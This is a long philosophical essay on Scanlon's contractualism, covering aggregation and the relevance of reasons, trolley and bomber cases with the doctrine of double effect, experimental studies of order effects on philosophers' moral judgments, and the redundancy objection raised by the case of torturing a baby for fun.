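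In Parfit's second case, Jack and the other patients will all die at 30 without treatment. Doctors can either enable Jack alone to live to 70 or enable everybody, including Jack, to live to 35. The individual gains are 40 years and 5 years, as before. Comparing people in pairs therefore again implies that the doctors should help Jack alone, even if there are a million other patients. Parfit says that this is clearly false. With only seven others, the two treatments would add the same total of 40 years, and he thinks it would already be better to share them out. So the reason to favour Jack in the first case was that he would otherwise have been much worse off than the others. Parfit thinks utilitarians go wrong by ignoring how benefits are distributed, not by adding them up.

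Parfit therefore advised Scanlon to drop the individualist restriction and let each of the many patients appeal to what the group would gain. To protect people like Jones, he also advised Scanlon to give more weight to the objections of those who are worse off. Parfit thought contractualism would still be a clear alternative to utilitarianism after these changes.

Scanlon can use his new argument to reach Parfit's verdict about Jack without taking this advice. One of the other patients objects, only on his own behalf, to a principle that lets the doctors spend everything on Jack. Jack's much larger gain counts against the objection, but the gains of all the remaining patients offset it, provided that an extra five years is the kind of gain that can offset an extra thirty-five. Parfit's proposal is simpler, but it also lets the football viewers combine their objections. Priority for the worse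 off protects Jones only up to a point. Even if his pain counted a thousand times as much, a large enough audience could still outweigh it. Parfit says that each of his patients would gain a *significant* amount, and he would presumably need that condition to exclude the viewers. So he and Scanlon both have to explain which small benefits don't count, and why.

### When reasons are relevant

In the 1998 book, Scanlon first answered this by suggesting that people think of some harms as "relevant" to others. Paraplegia is less bad than death but serious enough to be relevant to it, so it matters how many people would suffer each. A headache isn't relevant to death, so rescuers needn't count headaches at all. Zhang complains that Scanlon only labelled the intuition, without saying what makes one harm relevant to another or showing that counting relevant harms is consistent with his ban on adding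 across people. If he had shown this, he could have used it directly to justify saving the greater number, without the tie-breaking argument.

In 2025, Scanlon called the ban on adding up reasons across people a mistake. He had meant it to protect Jones, but he should have asked whether the viewers' reasons could count against Jones's in the first place. He thinks he missed this because he hadn't fully seen what follows from taking reasons as basic. Every bit of pleasure contributes in the same way to what Henry Sidgwick called "a mathematical whole", but reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision someone has to make.

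Relevance also depends on more than how serious a benefit is. Scanlon points out that the television company has led its viewers to expect an uninterrupted match. Some may have planned their evening around it, and subscribers to a cable channel may have paid for it. Turning off the transmitter would break an assurance as well as interrupt their enjoyment. Scanlon therefore treats the case like that of a person who must break a promise to help someone in need. He thinks relieving Jones's pain is clearly a sufficient reason to disappoint the viewers. The company's obligation to keep broadcasting then lapses for as long as it takes to free Jones, so there are no obligations to add up.

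This approach explains why the size of the audience matters when the company schedules maintenance, even though it doesn't matter when deciding whether to rescue Jones. If the company has to turn off the transmitter for routine maintenance, it still has obligations to its viewers, so it should do the work when it will interrupt as few of them as possible, perhaps at four in the morning. A ban on ever adding up viewers' enjoyment could not explain this.

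Scanlon then supposes that the viewers are strangers who have received no assurance. He argues that if their reasons didn't count when an assurance strengthened them, it is no surprise that they don't count without one. He grants that it may seem odd for an assurance to make the viewers' reasons both stronger and easier to cancel. But he thinks this shouldn't seem odd, because reasons add up only if people already owe it to each other to take them into account.

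The move from one viewer to all of them raises a difficulty. Suppose a hospital has promised a thousand patients a drug that will prevent paralysis, and then learns that the same supply could save one person's life. Saving the life may be a sufficient reason to break the promise to any single patient. But if it cancelled the promises one at a time, none would be left to add up, and the hospital would have to let a thousand people become paralysed. This would bring back the ban on adding up different people's claims. Scanlon can answer that the patients still need the drug after we set the promises aside, and that their need is relevant. But the viewers also still wish to enjoy the match after we set the assurance aside, so he still has to judge directly that this wish is irrelevant to whether Jones should be left in pain.

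Scanlon asks whether we must take account of a stranger's momentary enjoyment, considered simply in itself, when we decide whether to leave someone in great pain. He calls this a broadly moral question about what kinds of consideration people owe each other, and it could hardly be anything else if the answer depends on the relation between the people involved. He thinks that the question's being moral causes no circularity where contractualism can answer it, as he believes it can when the company has given an assurance. Contractualism may not be able to answer it in every case, and he concedes that this weakens the theory's power to explain right and wrong in more basic terms.

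The charge that Scanlon fits his theory to the verdict is harder to answer here than it was for the rocks. His verdict about Jones has stayed the same while his explanation of it has changed. He first ruled out adding up different people's harms, then supplemented that ban with a relation between harms, and now relies on relevance to a decision. The requirement to consider everyone's reasons doesn't favour his present explanation either, since he seems to have decided to leave out the viewers' reasons. He would say that he has considered those reasons and found that they don't bear on the question. An intuitionist can agree and add that this is what she meant by seeing that the match doesn't matter.

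### Kamm, Tadros and Zhang on what to leave out

Kamm first drew Scanlon's attention to relevance with her idea of "irrelevant utilities". In her example, a rescuer can either save A's life or save B's life and also cure C's sore throat. Most people think C's benefit shouldn't break the tie between A's and B's equal claims. It would be wrong to take away A's chance of survival because saving B would also cure a sore throat.

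The example is awkward for anyone who relies on counterbalancing. Once A's reason has counterbalanced B's, C's reason is the only one left, just as X's was on the rock, and it should decide the matter unless something disqualifies it. So Scanlon needs an account of relevance even when the main stakes are equal, but he has no general account.

Victor Tadros describes irrelevant reasons as *disabled* rather than outweighed. An outweighed reason still counts for something, so enough others like it could prevail, but a disabled reason counts for nothing in that decision, and adding more like it makes no difference. Scanlon thinks this correctly describes how Jones's pain affects the viewers' reasons.

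Zhang tries to explain this with the example of a stamp collector who can't afford a rare 900-dollar stamp and would inherit the money if his healthy uncle died. The collector has no reason at all to hide his uncle's asthma medicine, not even a weak one that his uncle's life outweighs. According to Zhang, the value of a human life makes it inappropriate to count an improvement in a stamp collection against that life. The same improvement would be a good reason to take out a short-term loan.

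He uses a Rembrandt to distinguish two kinds of mistake. A struggling mother sells the painting to a buyer who wants to destroy it. She may have misjudged how valuable it is, but her family's needs were worth considering. Another owner folds the painting up to steady a wobbly table. This owner misunderstands what sort of value a Rembrandt has, since anyone who understood it would see that the wobble is no reason to ruin the painting. Letting someone die to cure headaches would be a mistake of the second kind, and Zhang thinks the person left to die could object that it disrespected the value of her life.

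Zhang's account gives a clearer reason for excluding headaches than Scanlon's does, and it fits contractualism well, since the person facing death can complain of disrespect on her own behalf. But it doesn't settle where to draw the line between a headache and paraplegia. A person still has to decide whether it would be disrespectful to weigh a migraine, a broken finger or a lost toe against a life. Zhang can explain what is wrong with a mistaken answer, but he has to rely on a judgment about each case to find the right one.

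Alex Voorhoeve has proposed a more definite test. A weaker claim is relevant to a stronger one if the person who has it would be permitted to look after himself instead of helping the other. The loss of an arm is relevant to a death because a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but a headache is not, because he may not let a stranger die to spare himself one. Zhang objects that permission can also depend on other things, such as promises. If a man has solemnly promised to save a friend's life even if he loses both arms doing so, he may no longer put his arms first, but a third party deciding whom to help should still treat their loss as relevant to the friend's death.

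Choosing between groups is more complicated when the people within each group have different amounts at stake. Suppose that moderate harms are relevant to major ones and minor harms are relevant to moderate ones, but minor harms aren't relevant to major ones. The first group is one person facing a major harm, and the second is ten people facing moderate harms, who narrowly win. Patrick Tomlin asks what happens if one person facing a minor harm joins the first group and a million such people join the second. On Voorhoeve's view, a claim counts only if it is close enough in strength to the strongest claim on the other side. The newcomer to the first group therefore counts, because the strongest claims against him involve moderate harms, but the million newcomers to the second don't, because the first group includes someone facing a major harm. The added claim is enough to make the first group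 win, even though it gained one person and the second group gained a million.

Tadros avoids this by treating relevance as local. A minor claim can't offset a major one, but it can offset another minor claim, wherever the two appear. One of the million claims cancels the one added to the first group, so the ten moderate claims still win. Zhang adds a procedure that starts with the strongest claims and works downwards to find every claim that could affect them, directly or through others. He sets the rest aside, then lets the remaining claims offset each other from the weakest upwards. In Kamm's example, the sore throat can't affect either person's claim to be saved, so Zhang sets it aside.

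Joe Horton's example is harder for this procedure. The first group is one person facing a major harm, and the second is a million people facing minor harms, so the rescuer should help the first. Now fifteen people facing moderate harms join each group. Suppose that fifteen moderate claims outweigh one major claim, and that a million minor claims outweigh fifteen moderate ones. By Zhang's procedure, the million minor claims cancel the fifteen moderate claims in the first group. The fifteen moderate claims in the second group then outweigh the major claim, so the rescuer should help the second group instead, even though both groups gained the same claims.

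Zhang accepts this result. He argues that the million people could reasonably object if the rescuer still ignored them once there were claims that theirs could properly be weighed against. The person facing the major harm might reply that the thirty newcomers' claims balance each other, so their arrival should not have changed her position. Few people have a firm intuition about who is right, so we can hardly fit a theory to intuition here. If people's reasons for rejecting principles do guide moral judgment, they would have to do so in this case, but so far they seem to support both answers.

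## Bombers and trolleys: judging by cases or by reasons

Few people are confident about which of Horton's two groups a rescuer should help, but nearly everyone is sure that it would be wrong to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. Kamm and Thomson start from verdicts like this and look for principles that fit and explain them. Scanlon expects people's reasons to explain the verdicts, and he says that the doctrine of double effect, which many philosophers have used to explain the bomber and trolley cases, rests on a confusion.

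### Building a principle from trolley cases

Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* explains why the examples have to be so strange. To find out whether a feature matters morally, we need two cases that differ in that feature and hardly anything else, and such pairs are rare in ordinary life. Trolleys are useful because they run on rails, which removes questions about probability. Everyone in the examples wants to live, and nobody has done anything to deserve being hit.

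In Switch, a trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Footbridge, there is no side track, but the bystander can stop the trolley by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most philosophers think the bystander may turn the trolley but may not push the man. A utilitarian has trouble explaining the difference, since acting kills one person and saves five in both cases. The principle that killing is worse than letting die doesn't explain it either, because the bystander kills someone in both cases.

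Perhaps it matters that he has to lay hands on the man. Trapdoor tests this by letting him use a distant switch to drop the man onto the track. Kauppinen thinks that anyone who judged Trapdoor differently from Footbridge would struggle to defend the difference to other philosophers.

The *doctrine of double effect*, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, offers a better explanation. Under the doctrine, people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee as a side effect of doing good, even though they may not cause the same harm as a means to that good. In Footbridge, the bystander uses the man to stop the trolley. In Switch, the person on the side track plays no part in saving the five, who would be just as safe if the track were empty.

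Thomson's Loop case, from 1985, is a problem for this explanation. In this case, the side track curves back towards the five, and the trolley would still kill them if it didn't first hit a large man standing on the loop. Many people think the bystander may turn the trolley here too, although he needs the man's body to stop it. Philippa Foot had already described a case that poses the opposite problem. A hospital can save five patients by making a certain gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody can move. His death would be only a side effect, yet it seems wrong to make the gas.

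In 1985, Thomson proposed two conditions that fit all these verdicts. The bystander must save the five by shifting an existing threat from them to fewer people, and the means he uses must not itself infringe anyone's rights. Turning the trolley meets both conditions, even on the loop. Pushing the man infringes his rights, and making the gas creates a new threat.

Kamm's own principle is more intricate. Roughly, it permits an act that kills one person if what kills him is the greater good itself, or something so closely tied to it that the two are aspects of the same event, but not if what kills him is merely a means to that good. When the trolley moves away from the five, that movement is their escape, and the same movement kills the person on the side track. The gas is only a means of curing people. Kamm argues that the value this expresses is a kind of inviolability. If it were permissible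 to push the man, everyone, including the five, would be the sort of being that others may use in this way. Fewer people might die, but each would have a lower moral status.

The man on the bridge could appeal to inviolability on his own behalf, so the last step of Kamm's method brings her fairly close to Scanlon. But inviolability is much less detailed than the principle it is meant to support. Someone could believe in it and still think that sending a trolley at a person on a side track is as wrong as pushing the man off the bridge.

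Thomson herself came to think this was wrong. In 2008 she considered a bystander who could also turn the trolley onto himself. She argued that if he isn't willing to sacrifice his own life, and needn't be, he can't decently sacrifice somebody else's. For more than twenty years her verdict on Switch had been something for theories to explain, and then she gave it up because of an argument. This is a respectable way to reason, but it raises the question of how many of the other verdicts are secure.

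Makin (2012), in *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*, objects to treating verdicts as evidence at all. Someone who claims that there is a raccoon in the house can cite paw prints and an overturned bin as evidence, but these don't explain why the raccoon is there. Someone who claims that it would be wrong to tell Jones a certain story will say that it would hurt Jones's feelings, and this does explain why it would be wrong. Makin therefore thinks that the natural way to challenge a moral claim is to ask "Why?" and never "How do you know?"

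Although this sounds like support for Scanlon, Makin includes him among the theorists he criticises, and concludes that people are generally right to reject any principle that conflicts with a verdict they hold strongly. The contrast also seems exaggerated, because even if Maya can say why Anna was wrong to read the diary, Tom can still ask how she knows her reasons are good enough.

### Scanlon on the two bombers

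Suppose a pilot bombs an arms factory, knowing that the blast will also kill a hundred people who live nearby. Another pilot bombs a housing estate and kills a hundred people there to demoralize the enemy. Each raid would shorten the war by the same amount. Most people think that the raid on the factory may be permissible and that the raid on the estate is murder. Supporters of double effect say the raids differ morally because only the second pilot aims at civilians' deaths.

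Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, accepts the verdicts but denies that the pilots' aims explain them. Killing people is normally wrong, but in war there is an exception for force that can be expected to produce a military advantage, such as the destruction of weapons. The force must harm as few civilians as possible, and the harm must be proportionate to the advantage. The raid on the factory may fall under this exception. The raid on the estate doesn't, because demoralising people by killing civilians isn't the relevant kind of advantage. That raid would be just as wrong if the pilot had no interest in the civilians and only wanted to get home for dinner.

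Scanlon imagines an air force commander describing a planned raid to the prime minister. The raid would destroy a munitions plant and kill some civilians, and their deaths would probably weaken public support for the war. If the commander asked whether the raid was permissible, it would be bizarre for the prime minister to reply that it depends on whether the commander intends the deaths or merely foresees them. The sensible questions are how much the plant matters, how many people would die and whether there is another way to destroy the plant.

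The doctrine appeals to many people. In a review reproduced by Powell's, J. H. Barker says that Scanlon traces this illusion to a confusion between two ways of using a moral principle. Someone who uses it *deliberatively* asks whether she may do a certain thing. Someone who uses it *critically* asks whether a person reasoned well in deciding to do it. Intentions are relevant to the critical question because they reveal what the person took to be a reason. The pilot over the estate thought that the deaths of a hundred civilians counted in favour of his plan. This is a terrible mistake, and once we notice it, we easily conclude that the mistake is what made the raid wrong.

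Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, illustrates the difference with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only because he wants good publicity. The tyrant does what morality requires, but not for the reasons that make it required. According to Grover's review of *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon distinguishes an act's permissibility from its *meaning*, and holds that only the meaning depends on the agent's reasons and bears on blame. On this view, a pilot who bombs the factory because he hates the people living beside it acts permissibly, but we should think very badly of him.

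Scanlon accepts that intentions can affect permissibility when people are entitled to rely on a certain attitude, or when somebody misleads them about it. A man who pretends to love a widow to get her savings acts wrongly partly because of what he intends. But Scanlon thinks these exceptions are fairly unusual, and that bombing isn't one of them.

### Replies from defenders of double effect

Karol Wołk objects that Scanlon criticises an absolutist version of the doctrine, on which permissibility depends solely on the agent's intention. Traditional versions also require the harm to be proportionate to the good, so a good intention alone was never enough to make a raid permissible. The correction is fair, but the prime minister's reply would still be strange if intention were only one condition among several.

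Defenders can explain the strangeness differently. The commander is asking which plan he may adopt, and a plan includes what each step is meant to achieve. It would be natural for the prime minister to tell him that he may attack the plant but must not try to kill civilians. The instruction would also have practical consequences. If the bombs missed the plant and hit the houses, a commander who wanted only to destroy the plant would count the raid as a failure, while one who wanted to spread terror might send the planes back to the houses. Scanlon can accept this because he thinks intentions help us predict what people will do next, but he would still judge the next raid on its own merits.

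If Scanlon's diagnosis is right and supporters of the doctrine are confusing bad acts with bad reasoning, their verdicts should follow the quality of the reasoning. Suppose the pilot who bombs the factory never thinks about the people below, while the pilot who bombs the estate lies awake for a week and goes ahead only because he is convinced that he will save thousands of lives. The second pilot has arguably reasoned more conscientiously, but supporters of the doctrine will still say that his raid is the impermissible one. They don't seem to be confusing the two questions here. Scanlon agrees with them about the raid, but he has to explain their verdict by the missing military advantage, and the supposed confusion explains less.

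In 1989 Warren Quinn gave the doctrine of double effect a rationale that a contractualist might find attractive. The pilot who bombs the estate uses the people he kills, and would have no reason to bomb it if they had moved away. The pilot who bombs the factory does not use the people nearby, and would still bomb it if they had left. Quinn thought that people have a claim not to be used for other people's purposes without their consent. This looks like a personal reason in Scanlon's sense, so the people on the estate could appeal to it in rejecting a principle that permits the raid.

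Scanlon could accept Quinn's reason and still say that intentions don't matter. Whether a plan works *by* killing people is a fact about the plan, which anyone can check without knowing what the pilot intends. Kauppinen notes that Kamm, too, has argued that intentions are irrelevant in trolley cases. So some philosophers who reject double effect could agree with Quinn that being useful to one's killer gives a victim an additional complaint, and disagree only about whether that complaint has anything to do with the killer's state of mind.

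### Verdicts that Scanlon leaves unexplained

If killing a hundred people on the estate would end the war as quickly as destroying the factory, it isn't obvious why only destroying the factory should count as a military advantage. A contractualist can answer that nearly any killing of civilians might lower morale, so people everywhere have strong reason to reject a principle that lets armies kill for that purpose. This is a good argument against a general licence, but it is weaker against a narrow one, such as a licence for a single raid that is certain to end the war. People who condemn the raid on the estate, however, don't usually become less sure as the licence narrows.

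Footbridge and Switch are harder still. Before anyone knows where they will be standing, each person is five times as likely to be one of the five as to be the one who would be killed to save them. Everyone therefore has the same reason to want a principle that permits pushing the person in Footbridge as to want one that permits turning the trolley in Switch. A contractualist who wants to tell the cases apart has to find a further reason that applies only to Footbridge.

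She might appeal to fear. Murphy mentions that Scanlon's test takes account of the anxiety people would feel under a principle that let others sacrifice them by force to save a larger number, however unlikely this was to happen to them. But there is no clear reason for them to fear standing on a bridge more than standing on a side track. The man on the bridge can also say that he wants control over what happens to his body, but so can the person on the side track, who also dies.

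The contractualist might do better with Quinn's idea that people have reason not to want others to use them. This distinguishes Footbridge from Switch, but it also implies that the bystander may not turn the trolley in Loop. The contractualist could accept that, since people are less certain about Loop. Kamm's principle at least matches the common verdict on all three cases, though this is an advantage only if the verdicts are worth fitting.

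### Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same cases in different orders. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Besides trolley cases, they read about moral luck, such as two drunk drivers, only one of whom kills somebody, and about harmful acts versus failures to help, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person versus not offering one's own.

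People who read about pushing the man first tended to condemn both that and turning the trolley. Those who read about the switch first often approved of turning the trolley, but this didn't lead them to approve of pushing. The order affected philosophers at least as much as the others. Of the philosophers who saw the pushing case first, 73% gave both acts the same rating, compared with 54% of those who saw the switch first.

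At the end of the study, the researchers asked whether using one person's death as a means of saving several people is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing the death as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of the philosophers who had seen the switch case first said using the death as a means was worse, as the doctrine of double effect implies, compared with 46% of those who had seen the pushing case first.

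The gap was larger when the researchers ordered the trolley and moral luck cases to push opinion in the same direction. When both orders encouraged people to see a difference within each pair, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine. When both orders discouraged it, 28% did. For people with a doctorate in philosophy and some competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. They had all read the same cases by then. The order of the trolley cases didn't affect non-philosophers' answers in this way, perhaps because many of them saw no connection between the abstract question and the trolleys. Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers use their skill here mainly to find principles that rationalise verdicts reached for other reasons.

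In a sense, the philosophers did what Kamm recommends, since they moved from verdicts on cases to a principle that fitted them. But their verdicts partly depended on something with no moral importance.

In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone saw Switch and either a pushing case or a trapdoor case. The researchers asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others.

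The extra reflection didn't reduce the effect of order. Across all participants, the average rating for turning the trolley was 3.2 when Switch came first and 4.2 when it came second, with higher numbers meaning a worse act. That difference of 0.62 standard deviations is fairly large for a study of this kind. The rating for pushing changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. Philosophers who knew the trolley problem well, claimed expertise in it or said they already had a stable opinion were no less susceptible to the order effect than other philosophers.

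| | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| 2012: philosophers who rated pushing and turning the same | 54% | 73% |
| 2012: philosophers who endorsed double effect | 62% | 46% |
| 2015: all participants who rated pushing and turning the same | 24% | 45% |
| 2015: all participants who rated the trapdoor and turning the same | 46% | 70% |
| 2015: professors specialising in ethics who rated their two cases the same | 26% | 56% |
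| 2015: philosophers who endorsed double effect | 59% | 62% |

In 2015, the order of the cases again changed people's verdicts but made no significant difference to whether philosophers endorsed double effect. The earlier effect on principles may have failed to reappear because the new study left out the moral luck cases and asked half of the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers who didn't already know about such research took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to show whether the earlier result would have recurred. The evidence that order affects verdicts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it affects principles.

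Schwitzgebel and Cushman did find that people's judgments about another principle depended on which cases they had read. They asked whether it is morally better or worse to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way. Of the philosophers who had read about the trapdoor, 32% said harming someone this way was better, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push.

They also tested a well-known effect of wording. Suppose a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities adopt one of two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone but otherwise saves nobody. 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when a problem like this described the outcomes as deaths, but only 32% did when it described the same outcomes as lives saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

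### Later studies

Kauppinen describes an experiment in which Alex Wiegmann, Joachim Horvath and Karina Meyer gave ethicists a version of Footbridge with nine people in danger. When it came first, 32% thought it acceptable to push the man, compared with 55% when it came after a case with six options, one of which was to drop two people through a trapdoor. The extra options seem to have made pushing one person look more acceptable by comparison.

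Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports a larger study from 2021 that tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one case, a man on a pier can save five swimmers from a shark by making a loud noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople were more willing to agree that he should make the noise when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. The wording made no significant difference to the philosophers in this case, but it did when the choice was between a certain and a risky way of saving lives, as in the disease case. Across all five cases, framing influenced both groups. It influenced the philosophers slightly less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

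An earlier study suggested another bias, that philosophers judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves. But Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect and think it probably doesn't exist.

### How defenders of intuitions respond

Kauppinen objects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked the wrong question. Trolley cases are supposed to show which acts are permissible, but the participants rated how good or bad the acts were. Someone can think two acts are both impermissible but one is worse. This is a reasonable complaint about the equal ratings, but it doesn't explain why the rating for turning the trolley depended on what people had read a minute earlier.

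Kauppinen also thinks that philosophers can use their expertise only in its normal setting. When Thomson discusses Switch, her readers know which principle she is testing and have other cases in mind, but someone filling in an online questionnaire doesn't know what the example is for. He compares this to asking chemists to mix substances without thinking about what might happen. There is probably something in this, but sceptics will be suspicious, because he admits that he isn't convinced such expertise can be tested except by using one's own judgment of other people's judgments.

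His explanation of the order effect is more helpful. In trolley cases, the reason to save more people conflicts with reasons not to harm, use or interfere with someone. Reading about Footbridge first makes people notice the harm, so they judge Switch more severely. Reading about Switch first makes them notice the five lives, but this hardly affects their verdict on Footbridge because they are so sure that pushing is wrong. If he is right, people are responding to genuine reasons but weighing them badly. They can correct for this by looking at several cases side by side, as Kamm does.

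Kauppinen adds that careful philosophers don't put much weight on shaky intuitions. Jeff McMahan, for example, believes that a pedestrian may kill a careful driver whose car is about to hit her in a freak accident, but he says theories shouldn't be tested on this kind of case. Experiments have found that people's more confident verdicts are less easily swayed. But Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, points out that even if framing rarely changes which verdict people reach, it can change how strongly they hold it. A philosopher who weights intuitions by their strength may then weight some of them wrongly.

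Mutual criticism might correct such mistakes. If someone condemns turning the trolley only because he read about Footbridge first, colleagues who read the cases in another order are likely to disagree with him. But this works only if they did read the cases in a different order. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Michael Otsuka quotes his own suggestion that philosophers may approve of turning the trolley in Loop because nearly all of them first read that case in Thomson's article, alongside Switch. When he gave undergraduates a pushing case and then a looping case, before they had heard of Switch, most of those who gave an opinion thought it wrong to turn the trolley. In an online test that showed some people a similar case first, opinion was evenly divided. These results weaken any argument that uses Loop to refute double effect. However, Schwitzgebel mentions that he and Cushman took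 a preliminary look at published trolley papers and found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's final view.

Order also affects perception, and nobody concludes that we should stop trusting our eyes. How much these effects matter depends on how large and how common they are. In these experiments most people would probably have given much the same answer in either order, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves doubt that Thomson would have changed hers. But philosophers who thought their opinions were stable were no less affected than the rest, so feeling sure that one is an exception isn't enough. A single verdict on an unfamiliar case seems to be weak evidence, especially when the person has just considered a similar case.

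### Whether judgments about reasons are steadier

These findings would support Scanlon's method of comparing reasons only if order and wording affected judgments about reasons less than they affect verdicts on acts. Two philosophers have studied part of this question, though their aim was to defend intuitionism.

Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, examined Philip Stratton-Lake's suggestion that experiments on verdicts do not undermine Ross's view, because Ross claimed self-evidence only for prima facie duties. This defence requires people to make steady judgments about which facts count for or against an act. Andow asked participants whether the death of an innocent bystander counted against turning the trolley or pushing the man, and whether saving five people counted in favour. Their answers did not depend on whether they imagined acting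 themselves or read about a woman called Abigail. But about a quarter of the people in his first experiment denied that causing the death counted against the act, which is surprising if that truth is supposed to be self-evident.

Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that these people had answered a different question, about whether the act was right overall. He repeated two of Andow's experiments with 399 participants, including one on the order of the cases, and found that judgments about reasons can depend on order too. With the original wording, 91% of those who saw Switch first agreed that saving five lives counted in favour of turning the trolley, compared with 62% of those who saw the pushing case first.

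Dabbagh gave other participants a clearer version. He first asked them what the person should do, then told them to consider each fact on its own, without the other effects of the act. The corresponding figures were 95% and 93%, and order made no significant difference to any judgment. Overall agreement rose from 66% to 87%, close to the 90% who correctly worked out which of three people was the shortest.

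These results are encouraging, but they have limits. The participants came from an online panel and were not philosophers. They could only agree or disagree, so the experiment couldn't detect changes in how strongly they held a view. Dabbagh also acknowledges that his clearer statements combined two claims, that a fact was a negative aspect of the act and that it counted against the act. Some participants may have agreed mainly with the first.

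More importantly for Scanlon, Dabbagh asked only whether a fact counts for or against an act. If these judgments are as steady as they appear, they help Ross's view most. Contractualists must also judge whether a reason is *sufficient* to reject a principle, and nobody seems to have tested whether the order of cases affects those judgments. The disease experiment gives some cause for concern, because many philosophers chose differently between the same possible benefits and losses when the description changed. Someone comparing Grey's objection with White's could likewise describe White as gaining twenty years of life or as losing them, and could begin with either objection.

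## Torturing a baby for fun: does the test add anything to intuition?

Changing the order of examples would probably not make anyone doubt that it is wrong to torture a baby for fun. Thomson raised this case against Scanlon in *The Realm of Rights*. Her objection, as Suikkanen (2005) explains it in *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections*, is that the torture is plainly wrong because of what it does to the baby, and people would reject a principle permitting it for the same reason. So the fact that they could reject the principle seems to explain nothing. Scanlon tried to answer her in his 1998 book, but Suikkanen counts seventeen philosophers who made similar objections after it appeared.

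Paletta (2014) collects other examples in *The Structural Competence of Contractualism*. Kamm asks about brutal killings, and Simon Blackburn about principles of distribution that lead to vast inequalities of wealth. The brutality or the inequality seems to show that the killing or the principle is wrong before anyone asks which principles people could reject.

Critics use these examples to support two charges. The *redundancy* charge is that the contractualist test adds nothing, because the facts that would lead people to reject a principle already make the act wrong. The *circularity* charge is that people can decide whether an objection is good enough only by assuming that the act is wrong. A test can be redundant without being circular, as when a referee checks the video of a goal that everyone saw go in. Nicholas Southwood adds that contractualism isn't fundamental, because it depends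 on more basic considerations. Scanlon could accept a version of this, since he thinks wrongness depends on reasons, but he would deny that those reasons are already judgments about wrongness.

### What makes the torture wrong

Philip Stratton-Lake, whom Paletta endorses on this point, answers the charge of redundancy by arguing that Scanlon wants to explain what it is for an act to be wrong, not what makes particular acts wrong. A driver is speeding because she is doing 70, but speeding consists in exceeding the limit. The limit isn't redundant just because doing 70 explains why she is speeding. Similarly, the baby's agony makes the torture wrong, but its wrongness consists in the fact that people could reasonably reject any principle permitting it.

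Parfit argues that this answer makes the theory trivial. If "wrong" means "disallowed by a principle that no one could reasonably reject", Scanlon's formula is a "concealed tautology", which people could accept whatever their moral beliefs. Parfit thinks Scanlon should claim instead that being disallowed by such a principle *makes* an act wrong in other senses. On this view, the act is blameworthy and impossible to justify to others, and it gives the agent reason for remorse and everyone else reason for indignation. Scanlon conceded in 2004 that he shouldn't have presented contractualism as a theory of what wrongness itself is. He doesn't seem to have given up the idea altogether, since in the 2025 draft he again promises an account of what it is to be right or wrong.

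Parfit's advice seems to revive the charge that the test is redundant, because both the baby's agony and the rejectability of any principle permitting the torture now make the act wrong. He responds by treating rejectability as a higher-level property that includes the other properties that make an act wrong. The agony makes the torture wrong by giving people a decisive objection to any principle that permits it, so the two explanations are compatible.

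Paletta argues that the baby's agony alone couldn't explain why the torture is wrong. Sleeping with a best friend's fiancé is disloyal and causes pain, but those facts don't fully explain why it is wrong. If betraying the friend were the only way to prevent a terrorist attack, the betrayal might be permissible, even though it would be just as disloyal and painful. Disloyalty and pain make an act wrong only when nobody has a stronger objection to a principle that forbids it.

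The description of the baby case already includes a comparison of reasons, which is why the case seems not to need one. The words "for fun" give the only reason anyone could offer for the act. A surgeon who operates on a baby without anaesthetic, because she has none and the baby will otherwise die, may cause just as much pain and do nothing wrong. So the pain alone doesn't explain why the torture is wrong.

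This only partly answers Thomson, because Ross makes comparisons too. He would say that the surgeon's duty to save the baby overrides her duty not to hurt it, and that the torturer has no such excuse. He can say this without mentioning principles or asking who could reject them. Contractualism is more than a roundabout way of making the same comparison only if asking who could reject a principle brings up something that people might otherwise miss. It did so with promises, when Nadia had to consider how an exception would affect people's ability to rely on each other, but it brings up nothing new about torturing the baby, because every reason that matters counts against it.

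Scanlon replies to the charge in *Contractualism and Justification* (2021) with what he calls the remorse test. The way it is appropriate to feel bad about an act shows what kind of wrong it is. Someone who has filled the Grand Canyon with trash should regret spoiling something magnificent. Someone who has tortured a person should also recognise that the victim has an objection the torturer can't answer. Scanlon noticed the difference when Singer's article on famine made him feel that he was failing to respond to starving people's reasons for wanting help. He thinks we leave out this kind of wrong if we mention only how bad an act's effects are.

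The baby is an awkward case for this reply, because babies have no views about principles. In the draft, Scanlon says that the part of morality he describes applies only to rational beings, since only they can have reason to accept or reject moral standards. He thinks it is also morally objectionable to ignore the reasons that other animals' suffering gives people, but he doesn't try to explain these reasons through contractualism. In 1998 he included babies because they are at an early stage in the life of a being who will be able to assess reasons. It follows that torturing a baby is wrong in a different way from torturing a puppy, since contractualism covers only the baby.

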